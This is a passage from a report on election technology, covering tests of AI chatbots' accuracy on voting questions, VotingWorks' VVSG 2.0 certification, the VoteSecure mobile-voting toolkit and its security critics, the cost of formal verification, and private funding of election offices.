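Newer results are better but vary widely. The most detailed are in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation. It compares how six companies' models answered the same questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Forum AI tested four chatbots on news topics (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026), and the Brennan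 Center asked chatbots about election conspiracy theories.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates in six states; 497 answers | Factual errors in 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | Voting and candidates, mainly in three states; 402 answers | No factual errors, but many answers incomplete |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | News topics, including elections; over 3,100 questions | Factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers |
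| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states; 900 answers in English | 71% accurate and complete; 12% outdated or wrong |
| Brennan Center, published August 2026 | Election conspiracy theories | Every theory rejected, but factual errors in a third of answers |

The measured error rate ranged from zero to 36% in a single year. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as a mistake. In early 2026, States United counted an answer as accurate if every claim in it was correct, even if the answer left out something important. ChatGPT named only some of the candidates in 89% of its answers about governor's races, and none of these omissions counted as a factual error.

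The lack of errors also doesn't show that the error rate meets the standard of 1 in 1,000. At least 79 of the 402 answers were only lists of links, which made no claims that could be wrong. That leaves at most 323 answers, and by the rule of three, 323 answers without an error can only rule out error rates above about 0.9%, nine times the standard. The real upper bound is higher because the testers asked the same few questions repeatedly.

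De la Fuente and colleagues used a stricter test: they wrote a full answer to each question from official sources, and failed a response if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or lose a ballot. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time. The models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%. The average fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out exceptions or steps.

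The researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the national average may be better. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which can lack the safeguards of the consumer apps.

Some of the mistakes could keep people's votes from being counted. In 2026, Arizona gave voters five calendar days after Election Day to confirm a ballot signature that officials couldn't match. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days, so a voter who relied on them could have arrived two days late. Each of the six also gave, in at least one language, an outdated Pennsylvania rule that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a postal ballot. A court had ended that rule in 2025.

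The results also give some support to Sebes's insistence on looking things up, since answers that cited no sources were complete only a third of the time. The choice of sources mattered less. GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored almost equally well, although official websites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. An assistant can also find the right page and still omit an exception that a voter needs. In Utah, officials can accept a postal ballot without its four-digit identification number if the signature matches. When asked directly about the number, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. When asked broader questions about postal voting, they mentioned the number in nine of 36 answers and explained the fallback in only four of those nine.

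Official sources can also be missing or wrong. Norden said that many of the chatbots' broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had removed. He had no answer for what chatbots should do if a formerly reliable agency published false information. Sebes's Pit Crew would have to decide which official documents to trust.

### What the companies did for the midterms

AI companies did more for voters in 2026 than Sebes's argument would predict, and they relied on the nonprofit Democracy Works. It collects voting locations, deadlines and identification rules with the help of state and local officials, and supplies them in a standard format that software can read.

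- In April, Anthropic described a banner in its Claude app that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site, in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).
- In May, Democracy Works (2026) announced that it would supply OpenAI. By 20 October its data was live in ChatGPT, with links to official sources.
- In September, Google began adding official and Democracy Works data to its AI search features, as described in Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). The two have worked together since 2018.

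OpenAI also offered registered voting-system manufacturers and state election authorities free access to models that find software flaws. Anthropic's early-access programme in April had left both groups out.

The companies probably helped for reputational reasons, but their own evidence of quality is thin. Anthropic reported that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 test questions about the midterms. This measures whether Claude looked for an answer, not whether it found the right one. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers in June, before ChatGPT's connection to the Democracy Works data went live, so their figures can't show how much the connection helped.

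Companies can also change how they answer election questions. Around 2 February 2026, Google replaced many of its written answers with lists of links. The written answers had mentioned the state's official election site 56% of the time, and the lists never mentioned it. States United asked Google's AI why and reported that its response mentioned both accuracy and revenue, but a chatbot's response is weak evidence of its maker's motives.

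Democracy Works had an operating budget of $9.5 million in 2024, about 45 times OSET's, according to Impala's *Democracy Works Inc*. No single funder provided half of its income. The announcements of its work with OpenAI and Google mention no fees, and it still asked readers for donations in *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026). Donors may therefore be helping to pay for better answers in products from some of the world's richest companies. Democracy Works' data leaves out local elections in communities of 5,000 people or fewer. Because so many assistants use one supplier, a single mistake could also reach voters through several of them at once.

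Other AI products draw on Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American politics. VoteMate, a free ballot assistant, gained direct access to Ballotpedia's data in May, according to GlobeNewswire's *Ballotpedia Names VoteMate Official AI Partner* (2026). *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an earlier AI voter guide that Stanford researchers built on Ballotpedia data and evaluated during the 2024 election.

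### An assistant from a state agency

Sebes also underestimated what a public agency could do once it no longer had to train a model. Ohio's Secretary of State has deployed Eva, an assistant for county election officials that draws only on the state's election manual and annual calendar. Eva is close to Sebes's later design, which also bans material from the open internet.

Ohio's claims for Eva are cautious. The state's announcement, carried by the Highland County Press, described Eva as extremely accurate in testing but gave no error rate, and it warned officials not to rely on Eva alone during development. NASS's *EVA* (2026), the state's slides for a meeting of election officials, requires a person to verify the tool's answers. Trained staff can do that but voters usually can't, so Eva's example doesn't show that an agency could safely offer the same tool to the public.

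*VIOLETS* describes a chatbot for voters, designed by researchers at the University of Maryland, that uses official local sources. The researchers planned a randomised trial in Montgomery County during the November 2026 election to test whether the chatbot improved people's access to, understanding of and trust in election information.

Even small amounts of money for independent testing are still hard to find. On the donation site Manifund, the election specialist Genevieve Shea asked for $35,000 to write an open set of test questions and methods that election observers in any country could use. That was a sixth of OSET's 2024 budget. She planned to try the set in Latvia's October elections. Donors would get their pledges back if the appeal missed its minimum.

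## VotingWorks: a nonprofit voting system that passed federal certification

Unlike OSET and TrueMedia, VotingWorks, a nonprofit that makes voting equipment, had a published federal standard to build to and accredited laboratories that could test its work against that standard. Its system passed, and VotingWorks (2026) announced the certificate on 28 September, five weeks before the midterm elections.

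VxSuite 4.0 is voting equipment, not AI. Its scanners count paper ballots, and a separate machine helps voters mark a ballot using a touchscreen, audio or a breath-operated switch. The system's certification is the closest precedent for a nonprofit proving to an outside body that it meets a strict civic standard.

The standard is VVSG 2.0, the current version of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which the federal Election Assistance Commission adopted in February 2021. Each state decides whether and how to apply it. Some buy only federally certified systems, some require only that an accredited laboratory has tested the system, and a few ignore the federal programme.

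### From application to certificate

A maker starts by applying to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission and choosing a laboratory. VotingWorks chose SLI Compliance, a Colorado company, according to the commission's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Testing Application Package* (2025). The laboratory then writes a test plan, which lists the requirements that apply and explains how it will test each one. The commission commented on two drafts of the VotingWorks plan before accepting the third, according to its *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Plan* (2025).

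During testing, engineers read the source code and the manuals, run simulated elections, and try to break the security. A subcontractor heats, chills and shakes the machines and exposes them to electrical surges. When something fails, the laboratory reports it to the maker, which fixes it and submits it again. The laboratory then sends the commission a test report.

The last stage guards against election offices receiving software that differs from the version that passed. In a trusted build, the laboratory's engineers turn the reviewed source code into a working program under controlled conditions and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026) still required VotingWorks and SLI to state, under penalty of law, that they had made the trusted build,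 deposited a copy of the software and given election officials tools to identify it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | SLI begins its review |
| February 2025 | The commission accepts the application |
| 5 March 2025 | The commission approves the test plan |
| 10 June 2026 | SLI finishes testing |
| 27 August 2026 | The commission approves the third version of the test report |
| 28 September 2026 | VotingWorks announces the certificate, issued at some point in the previous month |

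*The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems*, a 2026 report from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, gives the best account of the scale of this work. SLI told the commission that a system may have to meet about 1,200 requirements. Many of them apply to several machines, so a full test campaign can involve 6,000 to 8,000 tests. The first system to pass, made by Hart InterCivic, took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory time. People in the industry said that makers typically pay the laboratory about $1 million.

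That fee is nearly five times OSET's entire 2024 budget. The commission's website still lists OSET as a manufacturer under its former name, the Open Source Digital Voting Foundation, but the January 2026 list of certified systems included none from OSET.

The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, an arrangement that Anderson blamed for lax security evaluations. The American programme has some protection against this, because the commission accredits the laboratories, approves each test plan in advance, and reviews individual test cases and results as well as the final report. It twice returned SLI's report on VxSuite with comments. These checks make it harder for a laboratory to win business by asking fewer questions, although SLI still depends on makers for its fees.

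### Ten million ballot positions

Bickley (2026), *Voting System Test Report*, contains SLI's results and lists test suites that add up to 2,948 cases. The commission's higher figure of 6,000 to 8,000 probably counts a case once for each machine or requirement it covers. Nearly a quarter of the cases, 708, checked whether the manuals would let an election office set up and run the system. Another 220 covered error messages and recovery, and 208 covered security.

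Only 22 cases tested accuracy, but they covered millions of ballot positions, the places on a ballot where a voter could make a mark. The whole system had to process 10 million positions without error, and each tabulator had to scan at least 1.55 million, according to the test plan, Bickley (2026), *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 EAC Certification Test Plan As Run*.

The system read 10 million ballot positions without an error, so by the rule of three its error rate is below about 1 in 3.3 million, with 95% confidence. For a single tabulator that scanned the minimum, the bound is about 1 in 500,000. Both figures assume that the positions are independent and resemble those on real ballots. Voters mark and handle ballots less neatly than laboratories do, so SLI ran a separate suite of ten test cases on faint marks, smudges, folds and perforations. The scanner had to read these ballots correctly or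 set them aside for a person to judge.

Testing an AI assistant to a standard this strict would be far too expensive. The laboratory knows what is on each test ballot, so a computer can check the scanner's count. Marking 10 million answers from a voter assistant by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 830,000 hours. Officials who doubt a scanner can also recount the paper ballots by hand, a backup that an assistant doesn't have.

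The VotingWorks certification procedure therefore carries over to AI more than the error rate does. A public body could publish the requirements, approve the test plan before testing starts, choose who may run the tests, and keep a fingerprint of the exact version that passed. All of these steps would work for a voter assistant that looks up deadlines in a table and whose model stays fixed.

### What failed, and what the certificate leaves out

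SLI found faults in the system's code, manuals, hardware and operation, and reported that VotingWorks had corrected all of them. Although VotingWorks publishes its code, outsiders can't read the list of faults or tell how serious they were, because SLI treats its detailed code review and test suites as proprietary. A fault could have been a badly worded instruction or a miscounted vote.

Some of the changes do appear in the test plan. VotingWorks replaced the hardware of its polling-place scanner partway through the project, so SLI tested the new scanner from the beginning, including the heat, vibration and electrical tests. SLI also wrote tests for the changes in six later software versions. According to the final plan, the polling-place scanner doesn't accept ballots from VotingWorks' own ballot-marking machine, so officials have to take those ballots to a central scanner.

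The federal certificate also doesn't cover the separate program that supplies VxSuite with the contests, candidates and ballot layouts. If that program put a candidate's name beside the wrong position, the scanners could count every mark correctly and still give a wrong result. Election offices test their ballots before voting begins, partly to catch such mistakes.

VxSuite 4.0 also can't handle ranked-choice voting, straight-party voting (one mark for all of a party's candidates) or primaries in which the top two candidates advance regardless of party. VotingWorks would have to add these features and pay for more tests before it could sell the system in places where the law requires the features.

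Each certificate covers one version. Small engineering changes need further review, and a larger change counts as a new submission. Hart applied for a certificate for the next version of its system on 7 August 2025 and received it on 26 June 2026, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026). A wait of nearly eleven months is tolerable for a scanner that an office will keep for a decade, but not for an AI model that its maker replaces every few months.

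### Companies got there first

VotingWorks was the third manufacturer to meet the federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) 2.0, after two for-profit companies, Hart InterCivic and Smartmatic. Hart received its first VVSG 2.0 certificate on 7 July 2025 and Smartmatic on 26 November, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026). By April 2026, six states had approved Hart's system, the company said when it announced its approval in Texas.

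This is strong evidence that companies, as well as nonprofits, will pay for assurance. Once the government had written a demanding standard and accredited laboratories to test against it, companies spent the money because they expected to sell more equipment. The certificate also solved much of the problem that buyers can't see a system's quality. Most of the officials the commission interviewed had only a vague idea of what VVSG 2.0 requires, but they can ask whether a system has passed without understanding the standard's 1,200 requirements.

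But manufacturers do not always build to a new standard once it is published. The commission adopted an earlier revision, VVSG 1.1, in 2015, and no manufacturer ever submitted a system for certification under it. For two decades, companies kept getting equipment certified to the 2005 version. Clear Ballot obtained a certificate under that version in November 2025, more than four years after the commission adopted the new one.

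Buyers' demands probably explain the difference. A few states now approve new systems only if a laboratory has tested them to the latest version of the standards or the commission has certified them to it. Some other states have laws that still name the old standards, which can rule out equipment built to the new version. A maker that meets a stricter standard before its customers ask for it bears the cost and may gain nothing from it.

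Some states also make manufacturers financially liable for failures. North Carolina requires them to post a bond or letter of credit to cover damage from defects, including the cost of a new election. This liability works better for voting systems than it would for voter assistants, because a recount can reveal a faulty count and the cost of a new election is easy to calculate.

The commission's report estimates that replacing all the voting equipment in the country with VVSG 2.0 equipment in 2028 would cost $2.71 billion. The estimate multiplies the number of machines that election offices reported in 2024 by prices from an informal survey of manufacturers. It excludes election management software, electronic voter lists, training and annual fees, and it may overstate the cost for offices whose newer machines need only an update. The manufacturers' trade association expects the new systems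 to cost 20% to 50% more than the previous generation.

The makers of the better voting system can't count on quick sales. If past trends continue, election offices will replace about 16% of their equipment by the 2028 presidential election and 54% by 2032. Federal grants arrive irregularly, and an office short of money can still buy a system that meets only the 2005 standard.

### What public code adds

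VotingWorks' clearest contribution is openness. Levine (2025) reported in *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* that VotingWorks puts its code online, while the three for-profit companies that dominate the American market guard their technology closely. VotingWorks was the first maker to seek federal certification for a system built on public code. Pamela Smith, who heads Verified Voting, a nonprofit that monitors election technology, told Levine, "I think it's a big deal." VotingWorks also publishes its technical manuals online, in *VxSuite TDP*.

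The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that anyone may study and change, wants every election system to work this way. Kooyman (2026), in *Election integrity requires free software*, argues that outsiders could then test the programs and suggest improvements long before a problem affects a result. Certification can't provide this benefit by itself, because a laboratory examines a system for a limited time against a fixed list of requirements, while an independent researcher can keep looking for as long as officials use it.

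Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read it. A voter standing at a scanner also can't see which program it is running. The fingerprint from the trusted build helps with this only if election officials check it.

Attackers can read public code as easily as friendly researchers can. VotingWorks accepts that all software is vulnerable and argues that what matters is how the maker manages the risk. AI has increased both the risk and the benefit of publishing code, since models can now search a large program for flaws quickly. Secrecy is a weak defence against an attacker who steals the code or takes apart a second-hand machine, so public code may be safer in the long run, but someone still needs the time and money to fix the flaws researchers find.

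Supporters of public code disagree about how much it can achieve. Kooyman praises VotingWorks, but her organisation holds that digital systems only add vulnerabilities to voting. On that view, an open scanner is better than a closed one but worse than using no scanner.

The hope that openness will restore public trust is the least certain part of the case. The commission's report cites research finding that voters' confidence depends partly on their experience at the polls and only weakly on choices such as which machines to buy. Some officials told the commission that new equipment can reduce trust among voters who are used to the old machines.

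VotingWorks' public code is close to a public good, since any other maker could study the design or build on it. But a company that put the same software on different scanners would have a new system, which VotingWorks' certificate wouldn't cover, and would have to pay for its own tests.

### Can sales alone pay for it?

VotingWorks aims to fund itself through sales, without donations. It started selling its system long before federal certification. In sales material that the New Hampshire town of Woodstock posted online, VotingWorks (2024) told buyers that an accredited laboratory had already tested the system against the security and accuracy parts of VVSG 2.0, including the 10-million-position test. It also pointed out that its competitors were selling equipment built to a standard from 2005, "before the first iPhone".

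This was a sensible way for a small organisation to pay for assurance. VotingWorks first bought the tests that mattered most to customers, used the results to win orders, and went through full federal certification later. It could do so only because some states let their towns and counties buy equipment without a federal certificate.

VotingWorks' finances are hard to judge from its public tax filings. They reportedly show income of $10.9 million and spending of $6.2 million in 2023, then income of $6.9 million and spending of $8.9 million in 2024. If those figures are right, the 2023 surplus of $4.7 million easily covered the 2024 deficit of $2 million. The drop in income, of more than a third, could reflect a few large gifts or the uneven timing of equipment orders, but the totals don't separate the two. The public copy of a US charity's tax return also omits donors' names, so readers can't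 tell from it whether the organisation depends on one or two people.

The commission estimates that new equipment would cost about $8 per registered voter in places where most voters mark paper ballots by hand. Offices have typically kept their equipment for 9.7 years, so the purchase price works out to about 82 cents per voter per year. Support and licence fees over a system's life can match the purchase price, in which case the total would be about $1.65 per voter per year. By this rough estimate, VotingWorks would need customers with about 5.4 million registered voters between them to cover spending of $8.9 million a year.

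It looks possible for VotingWorks to support itself through sales if it serves about 2% of the country's voters, but it would have to expand into several more states first. According to Kooyman, its machines are used in Mississippi and New Hampshire, which together have roughly three million registered voters. Supplying every county and town in both would still leave it well short. The 2% estimate is also generous, because it leaves out the cost of making and supporting the extra scanners.

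The new certificate should help VotingWorks sell its system, since some states buy only federally certified ones. The system will still need approval from each state, which can take months. Texas, for example, charges $3,000 for each component and sends examiners to inspect the system. Officials told the commission that they are reluctant to change suppliers because their staff know the existing machines and the current maker may offer a discount for trading them in. Although VotingWorks has passed the hardest test, donors may have to support it for some years while it wins customers.

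### Los Angeles County's publicly owned system

A government can also own the system. In 2018, California certified a vote-counting system that Los Angeles County owns, part of the Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP) programme. i360Gov described it as the first open-source, publicly owned election technology to win the state's approval. The county first used it that November, to count newly designed postal ballots.

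Los Angeles could attempt this because it has more than five million registered voters, about as many as VotingWorks would need to break even. The full programme cost roughly $300 million, or more than $50 per voter, though this paid for design and support as well as machines. In its first big test, the March 2020 primary, many people waited hours to vote, largely because the tablets that staff used to check them in failed to synchronise. Public ownership and state certification of the vote count did not protect voters from this check-in failure.

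The county hired Smartmatic to build its ballot-marking machines. VotingWorks' ballot marker now runs on a Smartmatic device, the VSAP-150, which suggests that the county's spending helped produce hardware that smaller buyers can use. This also makes the nonprofit dependent on a competitor for one of its main machines.

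## VoteSecure: a donor pays for mathematically checked voting software

The venture capitalist Bradley Tusk provided all the money for VoteSecure, a free toolkit for voting by phone. The Mobile Voting Foundation (2025), a charity, released it on 14 November 2025 with Free & Fair, the election-technology company that led the work. Its builders wanted mathematical proofs as well as tests. A proof can cover every possible input, which even a laboratory test on millions of ballot positions does not. They could attempt proofs because VoteSecure is conventional software, not AI.

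### Who paid, and how much

Tusk was Uber's first political adviser, and the company paid him in shares later estimated to be worth $100 million. By November 2022 his organisation had run 21 internet-voting pilots in seven states, according to The Intercept (2022). The companies that ran his early pilots kept their code secret, and security experts criticised them for it. A 2020 audit of Voatz, an app he had funded, found more than a dozen severe flaws, according to StateScoop's *Creators of the new and open-source VoteSecure*.

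The criticism led Tusk to pay for an open system instead. NPR's *The Push For Internet Voting Continues, Mostly Thanks To One Guy* (2021) reported that he had set aside $10 million and chosen two recipients from about 25 applicants. Assembly Voting, a Danish company, would build the part that sends the ballot, and the OSET Institute would design the app voters use to mark it. In an OSET Institute announcement (2022), Tusk Philanthropies said it chose OSET partly for its commitment to open-source election technology "as a public good".

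OSET received more than $1 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Source Election Technology (OSET) Institute*. Its income fell 82%, from $1.22 million in 2021 to $218,000 in 2023, probably in large part because Tusk's grant ended. Tusk had hoped to have a system ready for pilots by mid-2022.

Free & Fair asked the donor for money in October 2020, but he turned the company down. In late 2023 he paid it to review a prototype absentee-voting system, and in July 2024 he funded it to develop a new cryptographic core. VoteSecure appeared 16 months later.

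The total cost is uncertain. Tusk told StateScoop that the technology cost about $20 million to develop. In CBS News' *Voting by smartphone*, he said he had spent $20 million of his own money over four years. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The philanthropist who wants to transform voting* gives the same figure for all his charitable and lobbying work on mobile voting since 2017, so the software alone may have cost much less.

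### How a voter would check a ballot

VoteSecure is meant to let people detect a changed vote even if the voting software is faulty or malicious. Kiniry and Zimmerman, who led the project at Free & Fair, explain how this works in *An open engine for checking ballots*.

The voter makes their choices in an app, which encrypts the ballot. Before casting it, they can use a second device to check whether the encrypted ballot contains the choices they made. After casting it, they get a tracking code and can look for the same encrypted ballot in a public record. When voting ends, several trustees shuffle the encrypted ballots so that nobody can link a ballot to a voter. The trustees then decrypt the ballots together, since each holds only part of the key and none can decrypt them alone. The system publishes mathematical evidence that the trustees did not add, remove or change any ballots.

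Cryptographers call this end-to-end verifiability. It depends on people actually making the checks, which are voluntary.

### What the builders specified and what they proved

Much of the work went into documents that specify the system precisely enough for a computer to analyse. Free & Fair's *Rigorous Digital Engineering* describes these documents in detail.

The requirements model lists the system's requirements, including 47 for security, and is designed to link each one to its origin and to the code that fulfils it. It uses a fixed vocabulary with rules such as "a ballot cannot be both cast and spoiled". Automated analysis can find mistakes in such rules before anyone writes code. In one of Free & Fair's examples, a ballot box counts as full when the number of ballots equals its capacity, so a box with a capacity of zero is full before anyone votes.

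The architecture specification lists the components and the messages each may send. For example, only the digital ballot box can add entries to the public record, and the decryption keys stay on machines that never connect to the internet. The threat model covers more than 100 attack scenarios and attacker capabilities, and assumes an attacker with a nation-state's resources who is already inside the system.

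These documents are mostly specifications, and a program can contain mistakes even when its specification is clear, consistent and complete. The strongest mathematical evidence concerns the protocol, the rules for encrypting, shuffling and decrypting ballots. According to Free & Fair's release announcement, a draft book by the cryptographer Douglas Wikström sets out the protocol and proofs of its security.

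Free & Fair also describes the core cryptographic operations as "proven correct", but its evidence about the released code is incomplete. In its code repository, Free & Fair says that VoteSecure's assurance case, the structured argument connecting each security claim to its evidence, is a skeleton that still lacks evidence from the implementation. Kiniry and Zimmerman list stronger formal analysis among the next steps.

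| Part | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Written security proofs | Attacks outside the proofs' definitions and assumptions |
| Architecture | A formal model that software can analyse | Whether a finished product matches it |
| Released code | Automated tests and public review | Evidence for the assurance case |
| Voter's phone | A place in the threat model | Protection if the phone is hacked |
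| Complete voting system | None until a vendor builds one | Identity checks, servers, counting and certification |

Outside researchers found three flaws in the first versions of VoteSecure. Free & Fair corrected them with extra checks and a small change to the protocol, the part with the best mathematical support. A proof rules out only the attacks covered by its definitions, so people still have to look for others.

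### The researchers' objection

Even perfect proofs of the protocol wouldn't satisfy many security researchers. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, points out that a secure cryptographic scheme does not guarantee a secure voting system. The Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel made the same argument about VoteSecure in Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025).

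Appel's simplest point is that malicious software on the phone could show the voter one candidate and send a vote for another. It could also corrupt the checking app if that runs on the same phone. VoteSecure's threat model marks a hacked phone as "Out of Scope". The main defence is to run the checking app on a separate device, but Appel doubts that many people will do so. He cites research on voting machines that print a paper ballot, in which 93% of voters didn't look closely enough to notice a changed vote.

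A small number of checks could still reveal a large attack. Suppose malicious software changes 1,000 votes and 1% of voters, chosen at random, check theirs on a clean device. The chance that none of the 1,000 affected voters checks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten of them would notice the change and refuse to cast the altered ballot, while the other 990 altered votes would be cast.

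Officials would then have ten complaints and no way to tell whether they were true. If they cancelled the election, any group of voters could overturn a result by lying, but if they did nothing, the attack would succeed. Appel calls this the lack of a dispute resolution protocol. It is the harder problem because more checking would only produce more complaints that nobody can prove.

In January 2026, Appel and 20 other computer scientists signed Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. They argue that one attacker could change a huge number of internet votes from anywhere in the world, which is much harder with hand-marked paper ballots. They also cite a "clash attack" on VoteSecure that Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira described that month. In a clash attack, a cheating system shows two voters who made identical choices the same recorded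 ballot. Both believe their vote is safe, but the system can replace one of the two votes.

### The builders' reply

Kiniry and Zimmerman replied that they share the critics' goals but disagree about "what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". They also stress that remote voting already exists. Estonia has used it since 2005, and some American military and overseas voters return their ballots by email or fax. They argue that if such systems are going to exist, the most sensitive part should be open to inspection.

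This is a good argument for replacing email voting, which gives voters no comparable way to check their ballots, but a weaker one for offering phone voting to people who now use paper, as Tusk wants to do. He told StateScoop that he would start with city council and school board elections and might reach federal elections in a decade.

In an interview that Appel quotes, Tusk said that each jurisdiction could choose its own way to settle disputes. Appel replied that no known method works. Tusk also accepted that malware is a risk but objected to an "absolute standard of perfection", since polling places and postal voting go wrong too. Appel answered that those failures are usually local and recoverable, whereas an attack on phone voting could be large and invisible. Appel's argument is stronger, because Tusk considers how often things go wrong but not how many votes a single failure could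 change.

Kiniry and Zimmerman write that no public election has used any version of VoteSecure, and that developers still need to measure how it performs at realistic election sizes. Nix (2026) nevertheless argued in *Mail-in ballots are still under attack* that technology now makes it safe to expand mobile voting to many more cities.

### One donor's choice of problem

Tusk told StateScoop that companies wouldn't spend heavily on code they then had to share with competitors, so the work "either had to be done by the government, which wasn't doing it, or philanthropically". His reasoning fits the economic theory of public goods. He funded an open design that any vendor can use and any researcher can try to break.

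Relying on a donor also meant that one person decided which election problem deserved this effort. Tusk believes that low turnout in primaries gives extreme voters too much power and that phone voting would fix this. Many of the best-qualified reviewers think the product shouldn't be used in public elections at all. If the software did cost $20 million, the same money would have paid for about 20 laboratory campaigns like the one VotingWorks went through, or for 40 rounds of marking, at $40 an hour, for AI voter assistants in all fifty states at the standard of 1 error in 1,000.

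A donor with a cause can keep funding it for an unusually long time. Tusk has supported mobile voting since at least 2017, while TrueMedia's donor paid for one election year. The Mobile Voting Foundation also promises to maintain VoteSecure and keep it free for vendors. But such a donor is committed to the cause more than to any organisation working on it, as OSET's income shows. Tusk has also paid for lobbying, so he funds both the evidence about the technology and the campaign to adopt it. This makes checks by people outside the project more important.

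His gift also leaves most of the later costs to others. The campaign group Free Speech For People objects in *Misleading claims from Bradley Tusk and Mobile Voting Project* (2026) that an election office can't use VoteSecure without buying a commercial voting system built around it. Someone must also pay to test that whole system, because the proofs cover only its core.

### What a proof costs

The best-known benchmark for how much work formal verification takes is seL4, an operating system kernel, the small core that controls what other programs may do. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that they had proved about 8,700 lines of code correct. The work took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line. Nine of those years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the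 proof of seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

The team expected that proving a second, similar kernel would take six person-years. In later papers, its members put the total cost of seL4 at under $400 a line, or at most about $3.5 million. That can be good value for software that runs for decades in aircraft or medical devices, but few election offices could pay that much for a website.

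Proofs about voting also take a lot of work. Proving the security of Helios, an earlier internet voting system, took one person-year, even though the proof covered only the protocol and not a complete product.

Even the 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. VoteSecure's guarantees similarly depend on the voter having at least one trustworthy device.

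### How AI changes the price

AI is well suited to this work because a small, well-tested program can check its proofs and reject any invalid step, however unreliable the AI is. An AI that grades a voter assistant's answers, by contrast, can miss mistakes. People still need to confirm that the AI hasn't added a convenient assumption to the proof or proved something weaker than they wanted.

By 2025, AI could write many short proofs about software. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that each met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic proof, 44% in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, where proofs need more explicit steps. *AutoVerus* (2025), by Yang and colleagues, describes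 a system that proved more than 90% of 150 small Rust programs correct, more than half of them in less than 30 seconds or three calls to a model.

In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* With little human guidance, the AI model Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. It also produced a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Models have improved greatly since the 2025 tests, so those success rates probably understate what AI can prove now.

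The saving is largest where the specification is short and stable. At seL4's cost per line, building and proving a 1,000-line program that calculates ballot deadlines would cost up to $400,000. If AI did nine-tenths of that work for almost nothing, the cost would fall to about $40,000, and the main expense could be paying lawyers to confirm that the specification matches each state's law. AI can help draft the specification, but the proof checker can't verify that it describes the right rule, so a program built on Arizona's outdated signature deadline could pass the check and still mislead voters.

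Cheaper proofs would help VoteSecure in a similar way. AI could help connect the protocol's proofs to the released code and redo the proofs after each update. But it couldn't prove that a voter's phone is free of malware or give officials a way to settle a dispute.

### Why the proof stops at the language model

A deadline calculator has a definition of correctness that a computer can use. For a Mississippi postal ballot, the calculator only has to compare the postmark and arrival dates with the limits in state law, and a proof can cover every possible pair of dates.

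A voter might instead ask, "I put it in the box on Monday night, am I OK?" The right answer depends on where they live, which box they mean and when the post office stamped the envelope. Nobody has formally defined a correct reply to every such question, so there is no complete statement to prove. The model is also hard to analyse because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of written rules. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, such as that tiny changes to an image won't alter its label, but a useful answer about voting depends on what the voter means and on facts they may have left out.

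Developers can still prove that the conventional software around the model meets its specification. They could guarantee that a request labelled "Mississippi, postal ballot" always retrieves the Mississippi entry, that the date calculation follows the specified rule, and that the application never displays an entry past its review date. Testers would still need a large sample of real questions to measure how often the model applies the right label.

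## Money for election offices: federal grants, private grants in 2020 and the state bans

In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and his wife Priscilla Chan committed up to $419.5 million to help election offices run an election during the Covid-19 pandemic. The gift was much larger than Bradley Tusk's, and it went to election offices rather than software developers. More than half of the states have since banned or restricted private gifts to election offices. Some of the bans cover services as well as money, so they could also stop an office from accepting a free AI assistant.

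### The 2020 grants

The Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL), a Chicago nonprofit that trains election officials, received $350 million of the couple's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Funding for Election Administration* (2023). The other $69.5 million went to the Center for Election Innovation & Research, which made grants to states for voter education.

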